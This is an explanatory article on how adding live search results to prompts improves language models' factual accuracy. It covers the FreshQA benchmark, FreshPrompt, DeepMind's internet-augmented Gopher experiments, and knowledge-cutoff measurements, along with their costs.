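# Search-augmented prompting: how much live web results improve factual accuracy, and what they cost

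## Why language models miss recent and rare facts, and how this is tested

Search-augmented prompting aims to make a language model's factual answers more accurate without retraining the model. A program sends the user's question to a search engine and copies the text it returns into the model's prompt before the model answers. The method is meant for recent and rare facts, which models often get wrong because of how the models are built.

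A language model produces text by predicting one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and providers bill by the token. Developers train the model on a huge collection of documents, largely from the web, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions are good. Facts end up stored in those numbers as a by-product. The numbers stop changing when training ends, so the model holds nothing about later events. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing.

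### One question in three prompts

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) uses the example question "What is Brad Pitt's most recent movie as an actor?" The answer was *Babylon* in 2023 and *IF* when the final version of the paper came out in 2024.

In closed-book answering, the model gets only the question and must rely on what it learned in training. If its training data end in 2021 and the correct answer is now a more recent film, it will probably name an earlier one. This is a stale answer, meaning one that used to be true. The model may also abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer.

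Few-shot prompting puts a few worked examples, called demonstrations, before the question. A demonstration might be the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" followed by the answer "Florence." The question about Brad Pitt comes after four or five of these. The model can infer from them that the answer should be a short name, but the prompt still contains nothing about Brad Pitt's films, so this is also closed-book answering.

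A search-augmented prompt adds retrieved text as evidence. This is often a set of snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under its results, each with the page's title, source and date. For example, a snippet from late 2022 might list Pitt in the cast of *Babylon*, and the model only has to read it. Such a prompt can also include demonstrations, as the one designed by Vu and colleagues does. This complicates any comparison between "search" and "few-shot" prompts, since a search prompt may also be few-shot.

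### Where a model's knowledge stops

A model's training cutoff shows clearly in its scores on questions about dated news. *LLMLagBench*, by Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, uses more than 1,700 questions about events reported between January 2021 and October 2025, none of them answerable before the news broke, and scores the answers from 0 to 2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.80 on events of 2023, 1.68 on those of 2024 and 0.02 on those of 2025. Its monthly average fell from 1.57 for November 2024 to 0.63 for December and 0.14 for January 2025, Google's stated cutoff.

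Other models' knowledge declines before their stated cutoff. Anthropic gives August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5, but Pęzik and colleagues found that its score fell from 1.50 for December 2024 to 0.62 for February 2025 and 0.21 for March. This is probably because people keep writing about an event for months or years, so when the developer stops collecting text, relatively little has been written about the most recent events. Asking the model for its cutoff does not help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave September 2022, although its developer's stated cutoff was April 2024 and its last measured drop was in March 2024.

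Researchers can find where a model's knowledge ends without asking it any questions. *Dated Data* (2024) measured how well models predict *New York Times* articles from successive months, and found that prediction got worse from early 2020, exactly when the web data in those models' training set ended.

A model can also have learned a fact but fail to give it when asked. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on Vietnam's merger of its 63 provinces into 34 on 1 July 2025. At least 20 had learned of the reform, but 14 of those 20 gave only the new province for at most 11% of plain questions about old addresses. Adding just a date to the question brought some of them to 100%. An outdated answer therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the newer fact, and dated search results may help partly by supplying the date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*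 (2026) similarly found that no model's answers about 18 recurring facts, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, all implied the same current year.

Models can also miss rare facts that are decades old. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM-176B, a large open model, answered 25% of questions correctly when that count was 10 and more than 55% when it was 10,000. They also retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents. It did much worse on questions that many documents had supported, so the link is probably causal.

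### FreshQA

The test that Vu and colleagues built for changing facts is called FreshQA. Researchers and paid freelancers wrote 600 questions of the sort a person might type into a search engine. Of these, 500 form the test set and 100 are held back for development. The test set began with 125 questions of each type:

| Type | What it means | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never-changing | The answer almost never changes | What breed of dog was Queen Elizabeth II famous for keeping? |
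| Slow-changing | The answer usually changes over several years | How many vehicle models does Tesla offer? |
| Fast-changing | The answer usually changes within a year | Which game won the Spiel des Jahres award most recently? |
| False-premise | The question assumes something untrue | In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? |

(Djokovic was not allowed to play.) Some questions need one fact, while multi-step questions need several. The test excludes anything likely to change more than once a week, such as exact share prices and live scores.

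The questions stay fixed but their answers change, so the maintainers have to update the answer key. As of October 2024, they did this weekly or on request, according to the project's page, FreshLLMs. A question's type can also change. For example, a question about how long Elon Musk has been married to his current spouse has a false premise, but it would become an ordinary question if he remarried.

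Vu and colleagues graded every response in two ways. Relaxed grading looks only at the main answer, while Strict grading requires every claim in the response to be true and current. In their example, a model was asked who won the biggest single-tournament payday in tennis and answered Novak Djokovic, at the 2021 Australian Open. Djokovic is correct, but the tournament was the 2022 ATP Finals, so the response passes Relaxed and fails Strict. Two of the authors independently graded the same 100 responses and agreed on 99% under Relaxed and 96% under Strict.

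Under either grading, a model that declines to answer gets no credit, the same as one that makes up an answer. On false-premise questions, the model must point out the mistake, so "Zero" is not an acceptable answer to how many times Jeremy Corbyn has served as UK prime minister. A correct answer with a disclaimer about the model's cutoff fails Strict unless the fact obviously cannot have changed. For example, one model correctly gave the UN's membership as 193 but failed Strict because it added "as of" September 2021.

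Because of that last rule, the gap between the two scores partly reflects caution, although Vu and colleagues use it to measure hallucination, meaning invented content. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored 35.2% on slow-changing questions under Relaxed and 4.0% under Strict. They attribute the drop in its overall score mainly to refusals and to outdated answers, which often began with a disclaimer about its knowledge cutoff.

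### Closed-book results in April 2023

On 26 April 2023, Vu and colleagues tested models on FreshQA without search. The models included T5 with 770 million parameters, Google's PaLM with 540 billion, and OpenAI's models at the time. Overall accuracy ranged from 0.8% to 32.0% (ChatGPT) under Strict scoring and from 0.8% to 46.4% (GPT-4) under Relaxed scoring.

No model of any size scored above 15% on fast-changing questions or on questions about anything since 2022, under either grading method. GPT-4 scored highest, with 14.4% on the first group and 14.9% on the second under Relaxed grading. It declined to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions, compared with 16% for ChatGPT, so its low score on them is due at least as much to unanswered questions as to wrong answers.

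Models with a 2021 cutoff got some of the recent questions right, partly because some answers repeat. *Succession* won the Emmy for best drama in 2020 and had won the most recent one too, so a model could be right with old information. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also been trained on some text from after their cutoff. ChatGPT, for example, could give the date of Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which came five months after the model's stated cutoff.

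Given only the question, PaLM and T5 models of every size answered at most 1.6% of false-premise questions correctly. GPT-4 reached 66.9% under Relaxed evaluation, and Vu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained its models to catch such questions.

### What demonstrations could and could not do

Few-shot prompting is the natural baseline for search because it also improves answers by changing only the prompt. Vu and colleagues used five demonstrations from TriviaQA, an older set of trivia questions, and deliberately did not tailor them to FreshQA. The table gives PaLM's Strict accuracy on questions with valid premises, first with the question alone and then with the demonstrations added.

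| PaLM size (parameters) | Facts from before 2022 | Facts since 2022 | Fast-changing facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 16.2% → 24.8% | 2.1% → 3.0% | 0.8% → 0.8% |
| 62 billion | 16.3% → 35.5% | 3.4% → 5.5% | 1.6% → 3.2% |
| 540 billion | 20.6% → 56.7% | 2.6% → 8.1% | 0.8% → 5.6% |

Adding five trivia questions as demonstrations raised the largest model's accuracy on older facts by 36.1 percentage points under Strict grading. The demonstrations contained no news and almost nothing about the tested subjects, so the gain can't be new knowledge. A good part of it came from tidier output, because raw PaLM tended to ramble into imaginary conversation and leave stray formatting marks, which Strict grading penalised. Under Relaxed grading, the model already scored 34.8% on the same facts when given only the question, and the demonstrations raised that to 56.7%, a gain of 21.9 points.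 The other 14.2 points of the Strict gain came from cleaning up responses whose main answer was already right.

The remaining 21.9 points presumably come from facts that PaLM had learned but didn't recall when given only the question. This fits the larger gains in bigger models, which have more stored facts to recall. PaLM had few stored answers to fast-changing questions, and on these PaLM 540B went from one right answer out of 125 to seven.

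Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the demonstrations also spell out the reasoning, scored slightly higher than plain demonstrations on pre-2022 facts under Relaxed evaluation (64.5%). It scored lower under Strict (47.5%) because longer answers leave more room for false claims. On fast-changing facts it scored 0.8% under Strict, the same as the question alone. Demonstrations can also reduce accuracy, as they did for the smallest T5, whose overall score fell from 2.6% to 0.8%.

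Vu and colleagues ran few-shot prompts without search on PaLM and T5, with scores reported in the appendix, but not on GPT-3.5, ChatGPT or GPT-4. Their best-known result, a 47-point Strict gain for GPT-4 from putting search results in the prompt, is therefore a gain over the bare question, and the paper doesn't show how much of it demonstrations alone would have produced. I would guess that demonstrations alone would have helped GPT-4 less than they helped PaLM, since OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 to answer questions in a usable form.

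### How the test has aged

Closed-book scores on FreshQA have risen considerably since. In February 2024 Vu and colleagues tested a newer GPT-4 with an April 2023 cutoff, this time using an automatic grader. It scored 63.0% overall under Relaxed and 26.0% on fast-changing questions. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) reports 72.2% overall and 47.4% on fast-changing questions for GPT-5.2 without internet access, and 74.3% and 46.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used 418 questions from the April 2026 edition and found closed-book accuracy between 37.6% and 69.5% across 14 mostly smaller models. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 75.6% on a 90-question subset. The question sets and graders differ, so these figures show only the general direction of change.

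Part of the rise in accuracy without search comes from reusing the same questions. Many of the answers change slowly or predictably, and each new model trains on more recent text, so a question that needed fresh information in 2023 may not need it now. Higher accuracy without search also leaves less room for search to improve it. A model at 74% without search can gain at most 26 points, whereas GPT-4 in April 2023 could have gained up to 71 under Strict evaluation.

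To get round this, Zhang and colleagues generate new questions from recent news. On 200 questions about events of November and December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 21.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 20.5% without internet access. These scores probably overstate what the models knew, because some of the correct answers were inferences. For example, one question asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock allegedly used to load drug-smuggling boats. Many of the leading models correctly answered the CIA, inferring it from the agency's long record of covert operations abroad.

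## Adding web passages to a few-shot prompt

An earlier DeepMind paper, *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering* (Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2022), separates the effect of search from the effect of demonstrations, which the GPT-4 results of Vu and colleagues don't do. It tested DeepMind's Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters and training data up to November 2020, using the same 15 demonstration questions with and without web passages. The difference in scores shows what the passages add to few-shot prompting.

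The method was tested on four datasets. Natural Questions has real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia. HotpotQA has multi-step questions. FEVER asks whether a claim is true, false or impossible to settle from the evidence. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need several facts, such as whether a sloth could watch a whole episode of *Scrubs* underwater.

### Finding the passages

The program sends the question to Google word for word, fetches the top 20 pages and strips them to plain text. The pages averaged 2,056 words, or about 41,000 words for all 20, but Gopher could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. The program therefore cuts the pages into six-sentence passages, ranks them by how well their words match the question, and keeps the top 50.

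The ranking uses TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which weights each word in a passage by the number of times it occurs there multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. With 1,000 passages and base-10 logarithms, a word that occurs in all of them has a weight of 0, while a word that occurs in only ten has a weight of 2 per occurrence. In the question "where was the movie the glass castle filmed", "castle" therefore has a high weight and "the" has almost none. The program compares the question's list of weights with each passage's list by cosine similarity, which is 0 if they have no weighted words in common and 1 if they have the same words in the same proportions.

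TF-IDF matches words rather than meanings. For the question about *The Glass Castle*, Natural Questions supplies the evidence "Principal photography began on May 20, 2016, in Welch, West Virginia." This sentence answers the question but shares no words with it, so on its own it would score zero. A six-sentence passage is more likely to score above zero because one of the other sentences may name the film.

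### Fifty prompts and 200 answers

Each of the 50 passages goes into a separate prompt. The prompt opens with the 15 demonstrations, each made up of evidence, a question and an answer, and ends with the passage and the user's question. The evidence in the demonstrations comes from the dataset and is usually relevant to the question. Several of the FEVER demonstrations, however, pair a claim with unrelated text, as examples of claims that the evidence can't settle. Lazaridou and colleagues also tried putting the question before the evidence, which lowered accuracy on all four datasets. They suspect the model struggled when a long passage separated the question from the answer.

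Gopher then samples four answers to each prompt, which gives 200 candidates. For FEVER and StrategyQA, where the answers are fixed labels, it instead computes the probability of each label given each passage.

Finally, the program scores the candidates and returns the best one. Lazaridou and colleagues compared four ways to score them. Below, a is the answer, q is the question, p is the passage, and P(a | q, p) is the probability of the answer given the question and the passage.

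- Answer probability is P(a | q, p), or how likely Gopher was to write this answer after reading the passage and the question.
- The RAG score (for "retrieval-augmented generation") multiplies the answer probability by the passage's TF-IDF similarity to the question and adds up the results over the passages. An answer does well if its passage matches the question closely or if several passages lead to it.
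- The noisy-channel score is P(q | a, p) × P(a | p) ÷ P(q | p). Its main term is how well the passage and the answer together predict the question.
- The product of experts combines all these probabilities with P(p | q), the probability of the passage given the question. The team tuned the weight of each on a held-out 10% of the data.

The noisy-channel score can catch an answer that comes from the right passage but answers a different question. For example, a model asked where *The Glass Castle* was filmed might read a passage about the film and answer "May 20, 2016". This answer gets a low score because, given that date, a question about when filming began is much more likely than one about where it took place.

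The noisy-channel formula equals P(a | q, p) by Bayes's rule, so it would add nothing to the answer probability if the probabilities were perfectly consistent. In practice, each term comes from a separately prompted model, and the estimates have different errors. Gopher estimated the answer probability, and a 7-billion-parameter version of it estimated the other terms. The two most informative terms were the answer probability and P(q | a, p).

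### Results for Gopher

The table gives accuracy in percent. "Ideal passages" are the evidence passages the dataset supplies. The columns with 200 answers give the accuracy of the most probable answer, except for the "best reranking" column, which uses the product of experts.

| Dataset | Closed-book, 1 answer | Search, 1 answer | Closed-book, 200 answers | Search, 200 answers | Search, best reranking | Ideal passages, 200 answers |
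| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 21.7 | 23.1 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 38.4 | 61.7 |
| HotpotQA | 20.7 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 26.3 | 30.3 | 54.8 |
| FEVER | 44.5 | 52.2 | 44.5 | 52.0 | 57.2 | 66.6 |
| StrategyQA | 61.0 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 80.4 |

With one passage and one answer, search added only 1.4 points on Natural Questions and 0.1 on StrategyQA, but 3.8 on HotpotQA and 7.7 on FEVER. The full system did better on all four, but still scored below the best models trained specifically for the task on three of them. Those models scored 51.4 on Natural Questions, 65.2 on HotpotQA and 73.2 on FEVER.

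### How much of the gain comes from search

On Natural Questions, the full system scored 16.7 points more than closed-book Gopher with a single answer. Of that gain, 4.1 points came without search, from having Gopher write 200 answers and keeping the most probable. Adding search, still with 200 answers, gained another 6.9 points, and better reranking added the remaining 5.7.

This split depends on the order of the steps. If search comes first, it adds only 1.4 points, and going from one passage and one answer to 50 passages and 200 answers then adds 9.6. Search and extra computation each improve accuracy more when combined with the other. Lazaridou and colleagues found that closed-book accuracy levelled off at around 50 samples because the same prompt kept producing similar answers. Fifty different passages give the model many more chances to find the right answer.

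The 6.9 points are the best estimate of what search contributed at this scale, although the search prompts were also longer and took more computation. The 5.7 points from reranking are harder to attribute. The closed-book model had no weights tuned on labelled data and no comparable reranking, even though a program could also score its answers by how well they predict the question.

On HotpotQA, sampling more answers gave the closed-book model just 0.5 points, while search with the same number of answers added 5.1. On FEVER, the whole gain came from the first passage, and 49 more made no difference until the program used better reranking. On StrategyQA, accuracy improved only with the extra passages.

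The small gain with one answer on Natural Questions may also be due to random sampling. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, reports that the closed-book model scored 24.5% on Natural Questions with five demonstrations and 28.2% with 64. That test used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers during generation instead of picking words at random. Both scores are higher than the 23.1% Gopher scored with a web passage and random sampling. Beam search would probably have raised that score too, so the comparison doesn't show that a single passage is useless.

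Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) later found a much larger gain from one search result. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, they gave Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, few-shot prompts with and without Google's top result. Adding the result raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 29.6% to 41.0%. They steered the search towards Wikipedia, where the dataset's answers come from, which probably made the top result more useful than the best TF-IDF match from 20 assorted web pages. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell from 65.6% to 62.1%, even though the model also received search results for its own sub-questions.

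Scores on Natural Questions and HotpotQA are low partly because Lazaridou and colleagues graded by exact match, which accepts an answer only if it matches one on the dataset's list character for character. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) found that one system scored 59.2% on Natural Questions by exact match and 68.9% when people judged its answers. Exact match may also inflate the gain from search somewhat, because the listed answers come from Wikipedia, and a model that copies a phrase from a web page is more likely to match their wording than one that answers from memory.

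### Where the system lost questions

Google usually found the answer to a simple question. On Natural Questions, the 50 passages included a correct answer 85.0% of the time, compared with 84% for DPR, a retriever trained to find Wikipedia passages. On HotpotQA, the figure was only 55.5%. One HotpotQA question asks how Yeshahework Yilma's mother was related to the man who was Ethiopia's emperor from 1930 to 1974. Few pages are likely to match that query, and Lazaridou and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones.

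On Natural Questions, the system's passages contained the answer for 85.0% of questions, but it answered only 38.4% correctly, so it had the answer and still missed it on at least 46.6% of all questions. This figure somewhat overstates the failures, because a short answer such as a year can appear in a passage by chance and exact match rejects some correct answers. But most of the lost accuracy on this dataset must come from errors in reading the passages or choosing among the candidates.

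The runs with ideal passages support the same conclusion. They raised accuracy on Natural Questions to 61.7%, 29 points more than the Google passages with the same number of answers and the same scoring. Lazaridou and colleagues treat 61.7% as an upper bound, although a better model or better reranking could exceed it. Gopher still missed 38.3% of the questions when the right passage was in its prompt.

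Multi-step questions had a further handicap, since each prompt held only one passage and Gopher could not combine facts from different web pages. The HotpotQA demonstrations did combine such facts, because their ideal evidence often included sentences about two different subjects.

### Facts from 2021 onwards

*SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) collects questions whose answers depend on when or where someone asks them, and estimates that about 16.5% of Natural Questions are like this. To test the system on facts newer than Gopher's training data, Lazaridou and colleagues picked out 80 *SituatedQA* questions about facts from 2021 or later. Closed-book Gopher got 15.8% of them right, and search raised this to 22.4%. On the full set of questions, most of them older, search raised accuracy from 26.3% to 28.1%.

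As expected, search added more on the new facts, but 6.6 points is about five questions out of 80 and could be chance. The low score with search is more surprising, since the model had access to current web pages. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that what Gopher had learned in training conflicted with what it read. Other work from the time fits this explanation. Zhang and Choi found that models trained on older data lost roughly 15 points on present-day questions even with an updated set of documents. Gribovskaya, Lazaridou and Kočiský (2022) report in *Dynamic language understanding* that adding new articles to a searchable collection helped models adapt quickly, but that outdated language models still did worse than retrained ones.

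The design may also be a cause. TF-IDF doesn't use a page's date, and the prompt didn't include one, so a 2019 page could easily rank above a 2021 page, and Gopher would often have had no way to identify the newer one.

### Smaller models with search

Lazaridou and colleagues ran the same comparison on five smaller Gopher models, with 44 million to 7 billion parameters. The 7-billion model with search beat the 280-billion model without it on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and even the 1-billion model with search did so on Natural Questions. The 7-billion model needed only five passages to beat the 280-billion model. Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that searching the internet was "worth more than 273 billion parameters".

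A small model needs far less computation per token (about a fortieth in this case), which leaves room for longer prompts and more candidates. By the team's count, the small models with search beat closed-book Gopher on Natural Questions while using no more computation than it did. The team also found that when the program ranked candidates by answer probability alone, accuracy fell beyond a certain number of passages, perhaps because the models gave high probabilities to wrong answers copied from a passage. With the other ranking scores, accuracy kept improving slightly.

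Search helped small models much less on FEVER and StrategyQA. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters scored close to random guessing without search, and adding passages didn't make up for their weak reasoning.

### Why the design was expensive

The full system runs 50 prompts through Gopher for every question. Each prompt can be up to 2,048 tokens long, so the model may process about 102,000 tokens to produce an answer of a few words. The best reranking then adds up to 500 scoring runs on the 7-billion-parameter model, two for each of the 200 candidates and two for each of the 50 passages. The web search is cheap by comparison. Google's *Custom Search JSON API*, which the team used, costs existing customers $5 per 1,000 queries. Google will shut it down on 1 January 2027, so anyone repeating the experiment after that will need another source of results.

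Much of the processing is repeated because all 50 prompts for a question open with the same 15 demonstrations. Prefix caching now lets software process a shared opening once and reuse the result. *CARET* (2026), which applies a similar method to completing computer code, found that with caching, extra answers to the same long prompt add only a little to the computation needed for the first. Caching would greatly reduce the computation needed for the 2022 design, although the program would still have to process every passage and score every candidate.

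Some search systems still generate many answers and pick one, but score them with less computation. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) runs a search agent, a model that carries out its own series of searches, several times on the same question. It then favours the runs whose text overlaps most with what they retrieved. The scoring needs no extra model calls. With four runs, this method reached 65.9% accuracy, about the same as a rival method with eight runs (65.7%).

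Most later systems that search once put all their evidence into a single prompt, so the model can compare passages and combine facts from them. This became practical as models learned to handle longer inputs. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) tested such a pipeline on a fixed collection of documents, ranking them with BM25, a relative of TF-IDF. The pipeline used about 5,800 tokens per question, roughly an eighteenth of the maximum for Gopher's 50 prompts. Vu and colleagues also chose a single call for their method, and they left the 2022 system out of their comparison because of its "expensive inference cost", so their results don't show whether 50 calls would have been more accurate than one.

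## Putting a page of search results into one prompt

FreshPrompt, which Vu and colleagues built and tested on FreshQA, calls the model once per question instead of 50 times. A program fills a single prompt with a few worked examples, followed by most of what a person would see on a page of Google results, and the model writes one answer.

### Building the prompt

The program sends the question word for word to Google through SerpApi, a service that collects Google's results pages. It doesn't open the listed pages. Google has already picked a snippet from each page to suit the query, so the method doesn't need a ranking step like the TF-IDF one Lazaridou and colleagues used.

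A results page often has more than the ordinary ("organic") results. The program also takes the answer box, which gives a direct answer at the top of the page, and the knowledge graph panel, which summarises facts about a person or thing. It takes related questions that other people have searched for and entries from question-and-answer sites too.

Each of these items becomes a record with five fields: source, date, title, snippet and the words Google highlighted. For GPT-4, the program collects up to ten organic results, three related questions and three question-and-answer entries, plus the answer box and the panel if Google shows them. It sorts the records from oldest to newest and keeps the last ten. For GPT-3.5, it keeps the last five.

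The newest evidence therefore comes last, closest to where the model starts its answer. Vu and colleagues chose this order to make the model rely more on recent evidence. The program also uses dates to choose which records to drop, so it can drop Google's best match if that page is old and there are ten newer records.

Five demonstrations come before all this. Each has its own question and search results, followed by a short piece of reasoning that ends in the answer. Here is a shortened and slightly reworded version of the paper's example prompt:

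```
[four other demonstrations]

query: When did Amazon become the first company worth over $3 trillion?

source: cnbc.com
date: Jan 03, 2022
title: Apple is first to reach $3 trillion
snippet: Apple hit a $1 trillion market value on Aug. 2, 2018 ...
highlight: Aug. 2, 2018

source: bloomberg.com
date: Nov 09, 2022
title: Amazon is first public company to lose $1 trillion
snippet: Amazon's value falls to $879 billion from $1.88 trillion.
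highlight: Amazon market cap | trillion

source: barrons.com
date: Nov 10, 2022
title: When did Amazon hit $1 trillion?
snippet: Amazon's value peaked at about $1.9 trillion in July 2021.
highlight: None

question: When did Amazon become the first company worth over $3 trillion?
answer: As of today [current date], the most relevant information is
as follows. Amazon's value peaked at about $1.9 trillion in July 2021.
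Thus, it has never exceeded $3 trillion. Apple was the first company
to do so, in January 2022.

query: By how many seats do Republicans currently control the US Senate?

[ten records, oldest first]

question: By how many seats do Republicans currently control the US Senate?
answer:
```

The model continues the text from the last line. The demonstration shows the model how to infer from Amazon's peak value that the company never reached $3 trillion, which is not stated in any of the three snippets. The final question also has a false premise, because Republicans were in the minority in the Senate when Vu and colleagues ran the test.

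The question appears both before and after the evidence, which avoids the loss of accuracy that Gopher had when the question came only before the passage.

### Results in April 2023

In tests on 26 April 2023, FreshPrompt raised GPT-4's Strict accuracy on FreshQA from 28.6% closed-book to 75.6%, and GPT-3.5's from 26.0% to 56.0%. With 15 pieces of evidence instead of ten, GPT-4 reached 77.6%, the 49-point gain reported in the paper's introduction. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent, closed-book and with the standard ten pieces.

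| Questions | Strict | Relaxed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-changing | 12.0 → 59.2 | 14.4 → 61.6 |
| Slow-changing | 4.0 → 77.6 | 35.2 → 79.2 |
| Never-changing | 64.3 → 94.4 | 69.0 → 95.2 |
| False-premise | 33.9 → 71.0 | 66.9 → 75.0 |
| All | 28.6 → 75.6 | 46.4 → 77.8 |

Search results raised GPT-4's accuracy on fast-changing questions by 47.2 points under both gradings, but it still got about two in five wrong. Its accuracy on never-changing questions rose by 26.2 points under Relaxed grading, so search also helped with facts that were available when OpenAI trained the model.

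FreshPrompt improved accuracy less on multi-step questions than on single-step ones. Under Strict, closed-book GPT-4 did about equally well on both (25.9% and 27.2%), but with FreshPrompt it scored 66.7% on multi-step questions and 81.3% on the rest. A likely cause is that FreshPrompt searches only once, which Vu and colleagues list as a limitation. For the question "What country does the Wimbledon women's champion play for?", the results may name the champion without giving her country, and FreshPrompt doesn't search again to find it.

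### Google alone, Perplexity and Self-Ask

Vu and colleagues compared FreshPrompt with three other ways of using search. The simplest was Google with no language model, where they took the answer box as the answer, or the top result's snippet if there was no box. The second was Perplexity, a commercial answer engine that at the time combined GPT-3.5 with Bing. The third was Self-Ask, a few-shot method in which the model splits a question into simpler ones and a program looks each one up on Google.

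| System | Strict | Relaxed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google alone | 39.6% | 47.4% |
| GPT-3.5 with Self-Ask | 41.6% | 42.0% |
| Perplexity (GPT-3.5) | 52.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-3.5 with FreshPrompt | 56.0% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4 with Self-Ask | 47.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4 with FreshPrompt | 75.6% | 77.8% |

Google alone beat closed-book GPT-4 by 11 points under Strict and by one point under Relaxed. False-premise questions lowered its overall score. It got only 11.3% on them under Strict, since search snippets seldom include a correction of the premise. On questions with fast-changing answers, Google alone scored 32.0%, against 59.2% for GPT-4 with FreshPrompt, so a good part of FreshPrompt's value comes from having a model read several results and work out which one is current.

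Perplexity ran on GPT-3.5, so its 52.2% is comparable to GPT-3.5's 56.0% rather than GPT-4's 75.6%. Perplexity scored higher than GPT-3.5 under Relaxed grading, mostly because it did better on questions with false premises (58.1% against 41.1%). Its score was 14 points lower under Strict grading, so its answers often had the main fact right but something else wrong.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Self-Ask. Vu and colleagues used the original Self-Ask prompt unchanged, but they took FreshPrompt's demonstrations from examples set aside while building FreshQA, and a few of these demonstrations have false premises. With Self-Ask, GPT-4 scored 55.6% on never-changing facts under Strict, down from 64.3% closed-book. A Self-Ask prompt with FreshQA-style demonstrations might have closed some of the gap with FreshPrompt.

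### Which parts of the prompt matter

Vu and colleagues also changed one part of the GPT-4 prompt at a time. Each row of this table except the first is one of those variants.

| Prompt | Strict | Relaxed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard (10 pieces of evidence, 5 demonstrations) | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| 1 piece of evidence | 61.4% | 67.2% |
| 5 pieces of evidence | 70.6% | 74.2% |
| 15 pieces of evidence | 77.6% | 79.0% |
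| Snippets only, sorted by date | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Snippets only, in Google's order (top result last) | 74.0% | 77.6% |
| Snippets only, in random order | 72.4% | 75.4% |
| No answer box | 74.2% | 76.2% |
| No answer box, related questions or similar extras | 72.4% | 74.8% |
| 15 demonstrations | 74.6% | 77.2% |
| Longer answers in the demonstrations | 73.0% | 77.8% |

The amount of evidence matters most. Under Strict, going from one piece to five added 2.3 points per piece, the next five added 1.0 each, and the last five added 0.4 each. Multi-step questions benefited more than single-step ones, with scores rising from 46.3% with one piece to 70.4% with 15, presumably because a larger set is more likely to contain both facts needed. The one-piece score probably understates how much a single good result can help, because the sorting rule keeps the newest record rather than the one Google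 ranked highest.

The formatting improved accuracy surprisingly little. Removing the sources, dates, titles and highlights lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 0.8 points under Strict and 0.2 under Relaxed. Sorting the bare snippets by date instead of by Google's ranking raised accuracy by 0.8 points under Strict, or four questions out of 500, and made no difference under Relaxed. Random order lowered accuracy by about two points compared with either.

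Differences this small may be chance. A score near 75% on 500 questions has a margin of error of almost four points either way. Comparing two prompts on the same questions is more precise, but a gap of a point or two is still weak evidence. The effect of the number of pieces is well outside that margin.

The answer box and the other extras together raised Strict accuracy by 3.2 points, so a developer whose search service returns only organic results would probably lose a little accuracy. Tripling the number of demonstrations lowered Strict accuracy by one point. Longer reasoning in the demonstrations lowered Strict accuracy by 2.6 points but left Relaxed accuracy unchanged, so it introduced false details without changing how often the main answer was right.

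### Asking the model to check the premise

In another variant, Vu and colleagues added an instruction before the answer: "Please check if the question contains a valid premise before answering". GPT-3.5's Strict accuracy on false-premise questions rose from 36.3% to 59.7%, but on ordinary questions it fell from 62.5% to 27.1%. Overall accuracy fell by 20.8 points, probably because GPT-3.5 began rejecting questions with valid premises.

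The instruction worked much better with GPT-4. Under Strict, accuracy rose by 6.4 points on false-premise questions and fell by 2.9 on ordinary questions, for an overall loss of 0.6. Under Relaxed, overall accuracy rose by one point.

About a quarter of the FreshQA questions have false premises, which is probably a far higher share than among most real users' questions. At GPT-4's Strict rates, the instruction would raise overall accuracy only if at least 31% of questions had false premises. For GPT-3.5, the threshold is 60%.

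### How much of the 49 points comes from search

The 49-point gain is the most favourable version of the result. It comes from the best of the variants above under Strict grading, and Vu and colleagues tried all the variants on the same 500 questions used for the reported results. The same variant gained 32.6 points under Relaxed grading. The standard prompt gained 47.0 points under Strict and 31.4 under Relaxed.

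Much of the gap between the two gradings comes from GPT-4's disclaimers about its knowledge cutoff, which Strict grading often penalises. Gains on slow-changing questions were 73.6 points under Strict and 44.0 under Relaxed, and gains on false-premise questions were 37.1 under Strict and 8.1 under Relaxed. The two gradings showed identical gains on fast-changing questions, where closed-book GPT-4 gave few correct answers that Strict could mark wrong because of a disclaimer.

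FreshPrompt removes these disclaimers partly through its wording. The answer in its example demonstration opens with "As of today" and the date, and GPT-4 tends to copy the style of demonstrations. GPT-3.5's scores differed much less between the two gradings before FreshPrompt, and its gain was almost the same under both, at 30.0 points under Strict and 29.6 under Relaxed. About 30 points is therefore a better estimate of how much the method increased correct answers in 2023.

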